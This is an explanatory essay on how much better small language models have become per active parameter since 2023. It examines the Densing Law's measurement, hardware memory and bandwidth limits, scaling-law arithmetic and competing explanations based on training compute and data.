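# Can AI capability keep compounding on fixed hardware? Quality per active parameter over time

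## What quality per active parameter is, and what a fixed machine limits

A language model is a computer program that predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes each new token using a large set of numbers learned in training, called parameters or weights. People usually state a model's size by its parameter count, so a "7B" model has about 7 billion. Quality per active parameter is how capable a model is for the number of parameters it uses to process one token. It has risen quickly since 2023, so an unmodified computer from that year now runs far better models than it did when it was new. People disagree about how fast quality per active parameter has risen, what caused the rise and whether it can continue at a steady percentage rate, and forecasts of AI progress depend on the answers.

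Two models of similar size show the scale of the change. Meta's Llama 2 Chat 7B, released in July 2023, scores 16.4% on MMLU-Pro, an exam across academic subjects with up to ten options per question, according to LLMBase's *Llama 2 Chat 7B* page. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, it scores 22.7%, which is no better than guessing. Alibaba's Qwen team had released Qwen3.5-9B by early March 2026 and reports a score of 82.5% on MMLU-Pro. Design for Online's *Qwen* page lists the model at 78.6% on GPQA Diamond, a selected subset of GPQA.

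The comparison is imperfect. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 9B* lists the newer model at 9.7 billion parameters, nearly 40% more than the older one, and the model's MMLU-Pro score comes from its own developer. The newer model can also write out long chains of reasoning before it answers, which Llama 2 Chat was not trained to do. The extra parameters probably explain little of the gap, but the reasoning, which takes machine time, may explain a good deal of it.

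Dividing a test score by a parameter count gives a misleading measure of quality per parameter. In Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), the 9B model scores 32 on the firm's Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks, and the 0.8B model scores 9. That is under 4 points per billion parameters for the 9B and about 11 for the 0.8B, which makes the much weaker model look three times as good. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research institute Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, has the same problem. Researchers therefore tend to hold the score fixed and ask how many fewer parameters, or how much less computation, a newer model needs to reach it. A percentage rate of improvement has a clear meaning for parameter counts but not for index points.

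### Active and total parameters

Active parameters are the weights a model uses to process one token, and total parameters are all the weights it stores. A dense model uses all its weights for every token. A mixture of experts splits most of its layers into many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. In *Inkling architecture benchmark notes*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes Inkling, a model that Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026. Each of its 66 layers except the first two has 256 routed experts and 2 shared ones, and each token goes through 6 of the routed experts and both shared ones. Inkling has 975 billion total parameters, of which 41 billion, or about 4.2%, are active.

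Kimi K2.5, another model in Raschka's comparison, has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. It has as many active parameters as a dense 32B model that fits on a gaming card, but about thirty times as many total parameters. A developer can therefore raise quality per active parameter by storing more weights and using a smaller share of them at a time. This saves computation but doesn't help someone whose machine has run out of memory.

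### Memory, speed and time

Memory sets the first limit. A model's weights take up a number of bytes equal to the total parameter count times the bits per weight, divided by 8. The GeForce RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, has 32 GB of memory by NVIDIA's specification. A dense model with 32 billion parameters needs 64 GB at 16 bits per weight, which is too much for the card, but at 4 bits it needs 16 GB and fits. Storing weights in fewer bits is called quantization, and it reduces accuracy somewhat if a developer takes it too far.

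Actual files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts, probably because the storage formats add scaling factors and keep some weights at higher precision. Google's Gemma 4 12B, with 11.95 billion parameters, should take 6.0 GB at 4 bits, but Towards AI's *Open Models Find Their Role as Agent Token Bills Rise* gives its size as about 6.7 GB. The card must also hold a running record of the conversation, which grows with every token. A mixture of experts needs memory for all its experts, since any of them may be needed for the next token. Inkling at 4 bits would need about 490 GB, more than fifteen such cards can hold.

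Speed depends on active parameters because the processor must read every active weight from memory to produce one token. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can deliver data, therefore caps the number of tokens per second. NVIDIA lists the RTX 5090's bandwidth as 1,792 GB per second. Dividing that by the dense model's 16 GB gives a ceiling of 112 tokens per second. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, a mixture of experts, has 35 billion total parameters and about 3 billion active. It takes up slightly more memory, 17.5 GB, but each token requires reading only about 1.5 GB, which raises the ceiling to nearly 1,200 tokens per second.

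Arithmetic speed sets a separate limit on tokens per second. Each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model performs about 2 operations per active parameter per token, or 64 billion for the dense 32B model. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* lists 209.5 trillion operations per second for the card in a common 16-bit format, enough for about 3,300 tokens per second. The 3,352 trillion on NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page is a 4-bit rate that also relies on skipping weights equal to zero. For one user generating one answer, the bandwidth limit is therefore about 29 times lower than the arithmetic limit.

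| Ceiling on a 32 GB RTX 5090, 4-bit weights | Dense, 32B | Mixture of experts, 35B total, 3B active |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights | 16 GB | 17.5 GB |
| Data to read per token | 16 GB | 1.5 GB |
| Tokens per second, by bandwidth | 112 | 1,195 |
| Tokens per second, by 16-bit arithmetic | 3,270 | 34,900 |
| Time to write 24,000 tokens, by bandwidth | 3.6 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Time to write 78,000 tokens, by bandwidth | 11.6 minutes | 65 seconds |

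These speeds are upper bounds calculated by division. Real speeds will be lower because the processor also has to read the record of the conversation and do other work between layers. When the machine processes a long prompt or serves many users at once, each reading of the weights serves many tokens, so arithmetic can become the tighter limit. The rule of 2 operations also doesn't hold for every design. Raschka, in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, describes Nanbeige 4.2 3B, which runs the same stack of 22 layers twice for each token. A looped model like this does nearly double the arithmetic its parameter count suggests, so quality per active parameter overstates how efficiently it uses compute.

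The last limit is time, because users will wait only so long for an answer. Many recent models generate large numbers of reasoning tokens, text in which they work through a problem before answering. On its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an average of about 24,000 output tokens per task for Inkling Small, 45,000 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 78,000 for GPT-5.4 mini at its highest effort setting. The dense model in the table would need at least three and a half minutes to generate 24,000 tokens and more than eleven minutes to generate 78,000.

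Long answers can cancel the computation saved by using a small model. Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.5 9B used about 260 million output tokens to complete the index, while the dense 27B model of the same family used 98 million. Judging by tokens multiplied by parameters, the smaller model did nearly as much computation in total. It still needs only a third of the memory, but higher quality per active parameter does not necessarily mean higher quality per second of machine time.

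Hardware has changed slowly by comparison. NVIDIA lists 24, 24 and 32 GB of memory for three successive generations of its top consumer card, with bandwidth of 936, 1,008 and 1,792 GB per second. From the first generation to the third, memory grew by a third and bandwidth slightly less than doubled.

### The scaling law and training compute

Developers have a rough formula for what training buys. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from the version that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla scaling law after the model in that work:

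L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the error from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the error from finite data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to a set of training runs. The exponents are well below 1, so reducing either error takes a disproportionate increase in parameters or data. If α were one third, halving the error due to model size would take eight times the parameters.

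The formula implies that if a machine's fixed memory holds N constant, adding data without limit lowers the loss only toward E + A/N^α. That is the limit for a model of that size under a given training method. Getting below it requires changing the method (a better architecture, better data, or a better way of training), which in effect changes the formula's constants.

Training compute, the total number of operations in a training run, is approximately C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (active parameters for a mixture of experts) and D is the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes 2 operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes roughly 4 more. An RTX 5090 can comfortably run a 9-billion-parameter model, but training one on 10 trillion tokens would require about 5.4 × 10²³ operations, which would take the card about 82 years at its full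 16-bit rate.

Training efficiency is how little training compute is needed to reach a given capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that it improves severalfold each year, although the estimates there range from about 1.1 to 300 times. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in training efficiency since some base year. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* gives an example based on Epoch AI's estimates, in which physical compute grows fourfold each year and algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three, so effective compute grows twelvefold. At those rates, effective compute grows about 1,700-fold over three years, with algorithms contributing a factor of 27 and hardware a factor of 64.

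Training efficiency and quality per parameter are different measures. Ho and colleagues split the gain in effective compute into growth in effective model size (each parameter does more) and growth in effective data (each training token does more), and the two rates add. Their central estimate is that better algorithms double effective compute every 8.4 months. If both parts grew equally fast, effective model size would double only about every 17 months. Quality per parameter can also rise while training efficiency falls, as happens when a developer trains a small model for much longer than is compute-optimal.

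Frontier progress is the rise over time in the best capability that any model has reached. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the resources needed to reach a capability that some model already has. The owner of a single graphics card benefits mostly from catch-up progress, as when a model that fits in 32 GB matches a result that first required a data centre. Rapid catch-up does not by itself imply equally rapid frontier progress, because followers can work from the leaders' published methods and can often use their outputs as training data.

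### What "compounding" claims

Capability compounds on fixed hardware if it improves by a constant percentage each year. If the parameters needed for a given score halve every year, a model needs about a thousandth as many after ten years. The alternative is a set of one-off gains that add up and then stop. The Chinchilla law brought one such gain. Developers had been following an earlier scaling law, by Kaplan and colleagues, that led them to train models that were too large on too little data. Ho and colleagues calculate that correcting this balance, which a developer can do only once, cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of leading models.

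Compounding is hard to tell apart from a run of one-off gains on a chart, because the run looks exponential for as long as new gains keep arriving. Statistical analysis doesn't settle the question either. Ho and colleagues assume a constant exponential rate in their preferred model, and their doubling time depends on that assumption. They also tried models in which algorithms change the scaling exponents instead, and these fitted held-out data almost as well.

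Software gains can slow, as they appear to have done in linear programming, a standard method of optimisation. Ho and colleagues cite speedups of more than 1,000-fold from better software between 1988 and 1995, a doubling about every eight months. From around 2001 to 2020 the gain was 9-fold, a doubling roughly every six years, though a related and harder class of problems saw a 50-fold gain. The figures for the two periods come from studies that used different test problems, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason not to assume that a fast rate will last for decades.

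### Two meanings of fixed hardware

"Fixed hardware" can mean a single device that runs ever newer models, while the companies that train those models keep buying more computers. It can also mean a world whose total computing power has stopped growing because of regulation, a shortage of chips or electricity, or a lack of money. The two situations differ enough that evidence about one does not carry over to the other.

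An experiment on SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions, illustrates the single-device case. In 2020 work described by Ho and colleagues, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran 2019 solvers on 1999 hardware and early-2000s solvers on 2019 hardware. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, so twenty years of software progress had helped about as much as twenty years of hardware progress. The newer solvers made the old machines more capable, but their developers had 2019 computers to build and test them on, and the experiment cannot show how good the solvers would have been without those computers.

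The evidence on language models has the same gap, because every small model released since 2023 came out while training compute was growing fast. If compute were frozen, the factor of four in Forethought's example would drop to one, leaving at most the threefold gain from algorithms. That gain would also shrink if researchers need ever larger experiments to find new methods.

There are three main views of why small models have improved. The first is that the improvement follows a regular exponential trend. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) finds that capability density doubles about every 3.3 months, where density is the size a reference model would need to match a model's score, divided by that model's actual size. The second view is that the gains come from growing training runs, through overtraining (using more data than would minimise the cost of training) and distillation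 (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one). *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) lends support to this view. The third is that skills compress into fewer parameters while stored facts do not. Its main evidence is *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a study of 100 open models that found no detectable improvement in factual recall at a given size between 2023 and 2026.

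## The view that capability per parameter doubles every few months

The Densing Law is the claim that the highest capability per parameter among open models doubles about every three and a half months. Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University and ModelBest, the company behind the MiniCPM family of small models, posted it in December 2024, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a revised version in November 2025. At that rate, capability per parameter grows nearly elevenfold a year. If the rate held at every model size, a machine with room for a 9-billion-parameter model could within a year run the equivalent of a model with almost 100 billion parameters.

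The name "Densing Law" alludes to Moore's Law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* bases the law on the hypothesis that models of different sizes have the same density if their developers make them by the same process and train them fully. On this view, density describes the quality of the process, and any single model is a sample of what that process can do.

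### How the authors measure density

Capability density is a model's effective size divided by its actual size, where effective size is the size of the reference model that would match its test scores. Xiao and colleagues estimate effective size using the loss, which falls smoothly as models grow, even among models too weak to pass an exam. Measuring it directly from test scores would take a great deal of compute, because it would require training reference models as large as the effective sizes under study. Smaller reference models wouldn't be enough, because most score no better than guessing, and those scores can't be used to predict how larger models would do.

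They trained six sizes of reference model, from 5.2 million to 828 million parameters, on the data of their own MiniCPM-3-4B. Each size had several training runs, using between 10 and 60 tokens per parameter. The authors then measured how badly each model predicted the answers to benchmark questions, given the questions. The answers included worked reasoning, which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote for every question. To these losses they fitted the Chinchilla formula without its constant E for unpredictable text:

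L = aN^−α + bD^−β

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

The next step relates loss to score with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

S = c/(1 + e^(−γ(L − l))) + d

Here d is the score from guessing, c + d is the highest attainable score, l is the loss at the middle of the curve, and γ sets the steepness and must be negative because scores rise as loss falls. The data came from finished MiniCPM-3 models and checkpoints saved during their training. Xiao and colleagues fitted the curve on models under 4 billion parameters and held out two with tens of billions, whose scores the curve predicted well.

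Both curves can then run backwards. A model's benchmark score S gives an inferred loss L̂, and the loss gives an effective parameter count N̂. Since the loss also depends on the amount of training data, the authors have to choose an amount for the imaginary reference model, and they choose D₀ = 1 trillion tokens:

N̂ = ((L̂ − bD₀^−β)/a)^(−1/α)

Density is ρ = N̂/N. A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens has a density of 3. Finally, the authors take the models that set a new record for density and fit a straight line to the logarithm of their densities:

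ln(ρmax) = At + B

The variable t counts days since Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023, and A is the growth rate.

### The results and the case that they will continue

The 2024 edition covers 29 open base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions or hold conversations. It scores them on five benchmarks: MMLU, a four-option exam across academic subjects that preceded MMLU-Pro; BBH, which tests logical reasoning; MATH; and the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP. LLaMA has a density below 0.1, while Google's Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, released about a year and a half later, reach 3. The fitted A is about 0.007 per day, which corresponds to density doubling every 3.3 months.

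The journal edition covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University. The trend held with 22 more models and about half a year of new releases. The slightly longer doubling time may mean that progress slowed after late 2024, or it may only reflect the wider selection of models.

Mistral 7B was released on 27 September 2023. MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released on 1 February 2024, matched or beat it with 35% of the parameters. If the two models are equally capable, the number of parameters needed for that capability halved about every 2.8 months. OpenBMB, the open-source group that publishes the MiniCPM models, likewise describes the smaller model as similar to Mistral 7B on public benchmarks and better in Chinese, mathematics and code. Both comparisons come from MiniCPM's makers.

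Using an estimate that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 2.1 years, Xiao and colleagues calculate that the effective size of the largest model a fixed budget can run doubles every 88 days. Without any improvement in chips, the doubling time would be about 100 days. So if the law is right, better hardware adds little to the rate of growth.

They found that growth was slower before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. On MMLU alone, with models going back to GPT-3, the growth rate A was about 0.0048 before the release and 0.0073 afterwards, which shortens the doubling time from 144 days to 95. They attribute the change to the investment ChatGPT drew in and to good small open models, which let many more researchers take part with modest equipment.

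The same reasoning supports their forecast. They expect language models to bring large benefits to industry, which will keep attracting money and people, so the law should hold "for a considerable period". They add that AI systems able to do research on their own might speed up progress. They also say the law will hold only if evaluators keep replacing the benchmarks, because models will soon do well on the existing ones. The forecast depends on continued effort rather than on any property of neural networks that would guarantee a steady rate. The rate rose by half when investment rose, so it could presumably fall if investment fell.

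The paper's proposed mechanism is hard to reconcile with its founding hypothesis that models of different sizes made by the same process have the same density. It suggests that better data, algorithms and architectures raise the exponent α, so that loss falls faster as models grow. Suppose that, with ample data, the reference models follow L = aN^−α₀ and newer ones follow L = aN^−α₁, with α₁ larger. Setting the two losses equal gives a density of N^(α₁/α₀ − 1), which increases with N, so larger models would be denser than smaller ones made by the same process. Density would be the same at every size only if progress lowered the constant a and didn't change the exponent. The difference matters to someone with a small machine, because small models gain least if the exponent rises.

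Later models cast doubt on another of Xiao and colleagues' conclusions, that existing ways of compressing a model do not raise its density. They compared several models compressed by pruning (deleting the less useful weights) and distillation with their larger parents, and only Gemma 2 9B was denser than its parent. They suspected that the compressed models had received too little training. Mistral's later models are consistent with that suspicion. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes 14B, 8B and 3B models pruned and distilled from a 24B parent. The parent scores 81.0% on MMLU, and the smaller models score 79.4%, 76.1% and 70.7%. Compared with the Qwen2.5 family, using scores from *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the parent performs like a model of about 19 billion parameters and the smallest like one of about 5 billion. The smallest has 3.8 billion parameters, so its density by this measure is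 about 1.3, against 0.8 for the parent.

### Weak points in the measure

The equation for effective parameters subtracts bD₀^−β, the error that remains because the reference model was trained on only 1 trillion tokens. No reference model, however large, can have a loss below this error. As a model's inferred loss falls toward this error, its effective parameter count goes to infinity, and below it the equation has no solution.

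A simple example shows how abruptly this happens. Suppose that a and b are equal and that both exponents are one third (chosen for easy arithmetic; they are not the paper's fitted values). If we measure loss in units of a/10,000, the data error at 1 trillion tokens is exactly 1.

| Inferred loss | Loss left after subtracting the data error | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 8 billion |
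| 3 | 2 | 125 billion |
| 2 | 1 | 1 trillion |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 8 trillion |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 1,000 trillion |
| 1 | 0 | infinite |

Reducing the loss from 6 to 3 multiplies the effective size by 16, but the much smaller reduction from 1.5 to 1.1 multiplies it by 125.

Developers can lower a model's loss in this way just by training it on more than 1 trillion tokens. A model that follows the reference formula exactly, with no better method of any kind, but sees D tokens, has a density of

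ρ = [1 − (b/a)N^α(D₀^−β − D^−β)]^(−1/α)

This density equals 1 at 1 trillion training tokens and rises with more tokens. LLaMA trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. With the illustrative constants, the density at 15 trillion tokens is about 1.5 for an 8B model and 2.3 for a 70B model.

The improvement is real for whoever runs the model, since it gives better answers in the same memory. But density overstates how far the model could shrink. In the illustration, a trillion-parameter model with unlimited data has infinite density, but matching a trillion-parameter reference model still takes 125 billion parameters even with unlimited data, so the true saving is eightfold. The record densities of 2024 correspond to effective sizes of only about 12 and 27 billion parameters, which in the illustration is still far from the steep part of the curve, so the early results are probably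 only mildly overstated. The overstatement should be larger for later models that combine high scores with very long training runs.

The reference models are also very small. The largest has 0.83 billion parameters and was trained on at most 50 billion tokens, so the formula has to be extrapolated to twenty times as much data and, for Gemma 2 9B, to more than thirty times the size. Extrapolating that far magnifies small errors in the exponent. If the true α were 0.30 and the fit gave 0.33, an estimated effective size of 27 billion parameters should have been about 40 billion. The successful prediction for the two larger models doesn't rule out such an error, because it tested only the curve from loss to score. The formula also omits the constant E. If some of the worked answers are inherently unpredictable, large reference models would do worse than the formula implies, and the true effective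 sizes would be larger.

Benchmark ceilings cause a similar distortion. On a four-option test where guessing earns 25% and the ceiling is 100%, a rise from 90% to 95% implies almost three times as large a fall in loss as a rise from 60% to 65%. A few extra points near the top therefore look like a large gain in effective parameters, though they might come from familiarity with the test. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate depends on the benchmarks and reference models, and they ask for better tests.

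Fitting the line to record-setters can be justified because a user can always pick the best model available, but it makes the fit look better than it is. A running record can only go up, so a rising straight line will usually fit it well. The reported R² of about 0.91 (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a random sample of models. Measurement error also biases records upward. If ten models are equally good and their measured densities vary by chance, the highest will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. More model releases per year would raise the record even if the average stayed the same.

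Mixture-of-experts models have both a total and an active parameter count, so their capability density depends on which is used. The 2024 edition divides by a single parameter count, which is unambiguous for a dense model. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones, and *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives its base version 81.4% on MMLU, against 81.1% for the dense 14B model. Its capability density is therefore about half that of the 14B model by total parameters, but nearly five times as high by active parameters. The tenfold difference between the two counts equals almost a year of progress at the Densing Law's rate, so a trend line that switched from dense models to mixtures counted by active parameters would jump without any gain for a user short of memory.

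The scores come mostly from the developers' own technical reports. Xiao and colleagues left out instruction-tuned models because the tuning data may resemble the test questions. But they note that many developers now mix such data into earlier training too, and that some models are over-optimised for benchmarks. They plan to correct for this in future work by using newly written tests.

They also have a stake in the result. The reference models were trained on MiniCPM data, the loss-to-score curve comes from MiniCPM models, and MiniCPM-3-4B is one of the two densest models in the 2024 edition. ModelBest's business benefits if customers judge models by density. This doesn't show that the measurements are wrong, but reference models from another laboratory would be a useful check.

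In a footnote to *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, two researchers call the law suspicious. They object to the tiny in-house reference models, uncontrolled confounders and unspecified "statistical tricks". They also ask why the law is based on parameters and not compute, since developers may be using more and more compute on small models. The complaint about tricks is hard to assess without details. The researchers' own reanalysis confirmed the finding of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that factual recall at a given model size has stayed flat, though they note that the law was never meant to cover recall of rare facts.

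### The smallest model that reaches a fixed score

Finding the smallest model that reaches a given score, instead of calculating effective parameters, avoids most of these difficulties. The paper also explains the law in these terms, saying that in about three months a model with half the parameters should match today's best.

*LLaMA* (2023) reports a score of 63.4% on MMLU for the 65-billion-parameter model, with five worked examples in the prompt. The table uses this score as a convenient baseline for later base models, with their scores taken from *Qwen3 Technical Report* and parameter counts as rounded by the developers.

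| Model | Released | MMLU | Doubling time since LLaMA-65B | Size expected at 3.5 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 63.4% | – | 65B |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 66.6% | 4.6 months | 4.1B |
| Qwen2.5-3B | September 2024 | 65.6% | 4.3 months | 1.5B |
| Qwen3-1.7B | April 2025 | 62.6% | 4.9 months | 0.38B |

Over roughly the first two years, the number of parameters needed for this score halved every four and a half to five months. That is slower than the Densing Law, but still about a fivefold reduction per year. Qwen3-1.7B falls just short of the score, and a version large enough to reach it would have about 1.8 billion parameters.

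The rate since then is less certain. If no model smaller than Qwen3-1.7B has reached 63% on MMLU by October 2026, the average doubling time since 2023 has lengthened to 8.4 months. But a smaller model may well have done so. OpenBMB released MiniCPM5-1B in May 2026, and Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks it above every open model with 2 billion parameters on its Intelligence Index. If it also scores 63% on MMLU, the doubling time would be about 6.5 months. To match the Densing Law, a model with about 11 million parameters would have to reach that score now, and one with 7 million by the end of 2026. The smallest of Xiao and colleagues' reference models has 5.2 million parameters, and they report that most of those models perform at the level of guessing.

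The absence of an 11-million-parameter model for academic exams proves little against the law, because developers have little reason to build one. But models were already falling short of the law in 2025 at sizes where developers did compete. Qwen3-0.6B scored 52.8%, when under the law a model with 0.38 billion parameters should have reached 63.4%.

MMLU scores at a constant size also rose quickly and then levelled off. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reports a score of 45.3% for Llama 2 7B, from July 2023. Llama 3 8B scored 21 points higher nine months later, and Qwen2.5-7B added another 7.6 points five months after that. Qwen3-8B reached 76.9% in April 2025 and Ministral 3 8B reached 76.1% in December, both less than 3 points above Qwen2.5-7B, from September 2024. Higher scores on MMLU were still possible, since the largest Qwen3 model scored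 87.8%.

The rate for the same models is very different on other benchmarks. Alibaba's Qwen team tested two generations of its models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, which came out seven months apart. Interpolating between the Qwen3 sizes gives the size at which a Qwen3 model would match each Qwen2.5 model.

| Older model | Qwen3 size with equal MMLU | Halving time | Qwen3 size with equal MMLU-Pro | Halving time |
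|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.2B | 15 months | 1.4B | 6.4 months |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9B | 14 months | 2.8B | 5.4 months |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.6B | 26 months | 4.3B | 4.1 months |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29.1B | 52 months | 6.7B | 3.1 months |

These are rough figures from one developer over a short period, and the long halving times on MMLU depend on score differences of a point or two, but the contrast between the benchmarks is too large to be noise. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam that emphasizes reasoning more, the two largest comparisons come close to or exceed the Densing Law's rate. On MMLU, the 32B model of April 2025 was barely better than the 32B model of September 2024. Xiao and colleagues expected the choice of benchmark to change the rate only slightly. Here it changes the halving time by a factor of more than two at the smallest model size and about seventeen at the largest.

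The MMLU-Pro column also shows faster gains for larger models, as a rising exponent α would produce. This is bad news for the smallest devices. A single growth rate for density, taken from whichever model holds the record, would hide this difference.

Contamination could account for some of the MMLU-Pro gains, and testing on fresh text can avoid this problem. In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) tested 80 base models on fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code that they collected in July 2026. The better a model predicts text, the fewer bits it needs to encode it, so they measured how much space the text would take up when encoded with each model, as a percentage of its original size.

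Progress looks slow by this measure. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, needs 6.79% on average across the 14 categories of text. Qwen3-8B needs 6.80% and Qwen3.5-9B 6.59%. Among the 25 models that Tan and colleagues highlight, the smallest that matches Llama 3.1 8B has 7.2 billion parameters. Two years at the Densing Law's rate would have cut the size needed to match it to about 70 million parameters.

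Results differ between kinds of text in ways the averages don't show. Qwen3.5-4B, with about half the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B, beats it on computer science papers (7.07% against 7.35%) and Python code (4.83% against 5.08%). It does clearly worse on news (9.05% against 8.01%) and English encyclopedia articles (8.49% against 7.66%). So the parameters needed have halved in roughly 19 months for some technical text, but not for general text.

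Predicting raw text is a different skill from passing an exam. News and encyclopedia articles are full of names and dates, which require stored facts, and training on many worked problems may reduce a model's accuracy on ordinary prose. But the Densing Law's calculation also uses a prediction loss, though only for exam answers, and Tan and colleagues find that models that compress technical text better also tend to score higher on MMLU. If every parameter had become generally eleven times as effective each year, some of that improvement should have shown up here.

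A test of short, structured tasks gave a similar result. *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on 1,085 examples with expected outputs of only a couple of tokens. Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 67.1% correctly, while Qwen3.5 2B, which is larger and about 18 months newer, answered 65.0%. The difference is not statistically significant. However, outputs this short leave no room for reasoning, and much of the recent effort has gone into reasoning.

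Some recent comparisons of finished models, rather than base models, do show gains as fast as the law predicts. MiniCPM5-1B scores 17.9 on the Artificial Analysis index without generating reasoning tokens, while Qwen3.5 2B scores 16.3 with them. The smaller model came out less than three months after the larger one. This result deserves some weight because Artificial Analysis is independent of MiniCPM's developer, OpenBMB, which Tsinghua's language-processing laboratory and ModelBest founded. It suggests that colleagues of the researchers who proposed the law are good at building small models, whatever the faults of the measure.

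OpenBMB's next release shows a slower pace. MiniCPM5-2B, from September 2026, has 2.52 billion parameters. It averages 53.9 across 34 tests, against 51.1 for Qwen3.5-4B, according to the developer's own figures, reported in eWEEK's *MiniCPM5-2B Tops Larger AI Models in OpenBMB Tests* (2026). That is a 40% reduction in size in about six months, with a somewhat higher average. The smaller model scored higher on 20 of the tests and lower on 14. According to DataNorth's *OpenBMB releases MiniCPM5-2B*, it led by nearly 13 points on fixing bugs in real software and by about 10 on calling software tools correctly, but scored 70.8% on MMLU-Pro to the larger model's 78.0%.

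## The view that the gains are bought with training compute, data and larger models

On this view, small models improve mainly because developers spend more on training them, on data and on the larger models used to help train them. Progress on a fixed machine would then depend on how fast that spending grows.

### Byrnes's five categories

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) gives the clearest statement of this view. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, heavily revised the essay in February 2026 after criticism from readers. He warns that he wrote it quickly and has never trained a language model. He divides what people call algorithmic progress into five categories.

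| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Architecture, the procedure for adjusting weights | Under 10x in training efficiency since 2018, beyond the Transformer itself |
| Longer context windows | Compact storage of the conversation so far | Probably very important, but he gives no figure |
| Optimisation for particular hardware | Faster code, fewer bits per weight | Perhaps 20x over a crude first version, with a ceiling |
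| Data | Expert-written examples, filtering, text from larger models | Large, but he gives no general figure |
| Changes he does not count as efficiency | Training on human feedback, long reasoning, images | Important, but with no multiplier |

The Transformer is the architecture behind nearly all current language models. The figure of 10x also leaves out the one-off Chinchilla correction. Byrnes estimates that mixture-of-experts designs contributed a factor of 2 or 3, five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied contributed less than 1.5 in total, and everything they didn't study contributed perhaps 2. Multiplying the upper figures gives 9, or about 30% a year over eight years, far below the threefold annual gain in Forethought's example.

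The estimate may be too low. One reader objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six of more than forty innovations in the field, and that Muon, a newer procedure for adjusting weights, contributed a factor of 2. If so, Muon alone would account for everything Byrnes allowed for untested changes. He had already raised his estimate from 3–5 to about 10 after similar comments.

Another reader disputed the last category. Training on human feedback and reinforcement learning (in which a model tries many answers and learns from the ones that pass a check) let a small model match a much larger one trained without them. For someone with a fixed machine, that is a gain in quality per parameter, whether or not Byrnes calls it efficiency. His 10x is therefore an estimate for one category, not a limit on what better methods have contributed overall.

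Byrnes's argument is stronger for hardware-specific optimisation. According to one of his critics, training runs reached 30% of peak chip speed on a single chip in 2019 and between 38% and 55% in large runs from 2022 to 2025. Engineers spent much of their effort in those years keeping utilisation steady as clusters grew. On one unchanged machine, gains from higher utilisation are limited because no program can use more than 100% of the processor.

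As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's program for training a small language model from scratch. Karpathy reports that $73 of computing time now trains a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. He estimates that GPT-2 itself cost about $43,000 to train. The cost has fallen about 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months. Byrnes suggests that this is the product of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from the core algorithm, 2.5x from optimisation and 8x from better data.

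Those factors multiply to 600, but Byrnes chose them knowing the total, so they show only that his account is possible. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold and the halving time is about a year. The comparison also measures the cost of training, not how many fewer parameters a model now needs to match GPT-2.

### What longer training can buy

The simplest way to improve a small model is to train it on more text. The Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, estimates how much this can help. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) introduced both the formula and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

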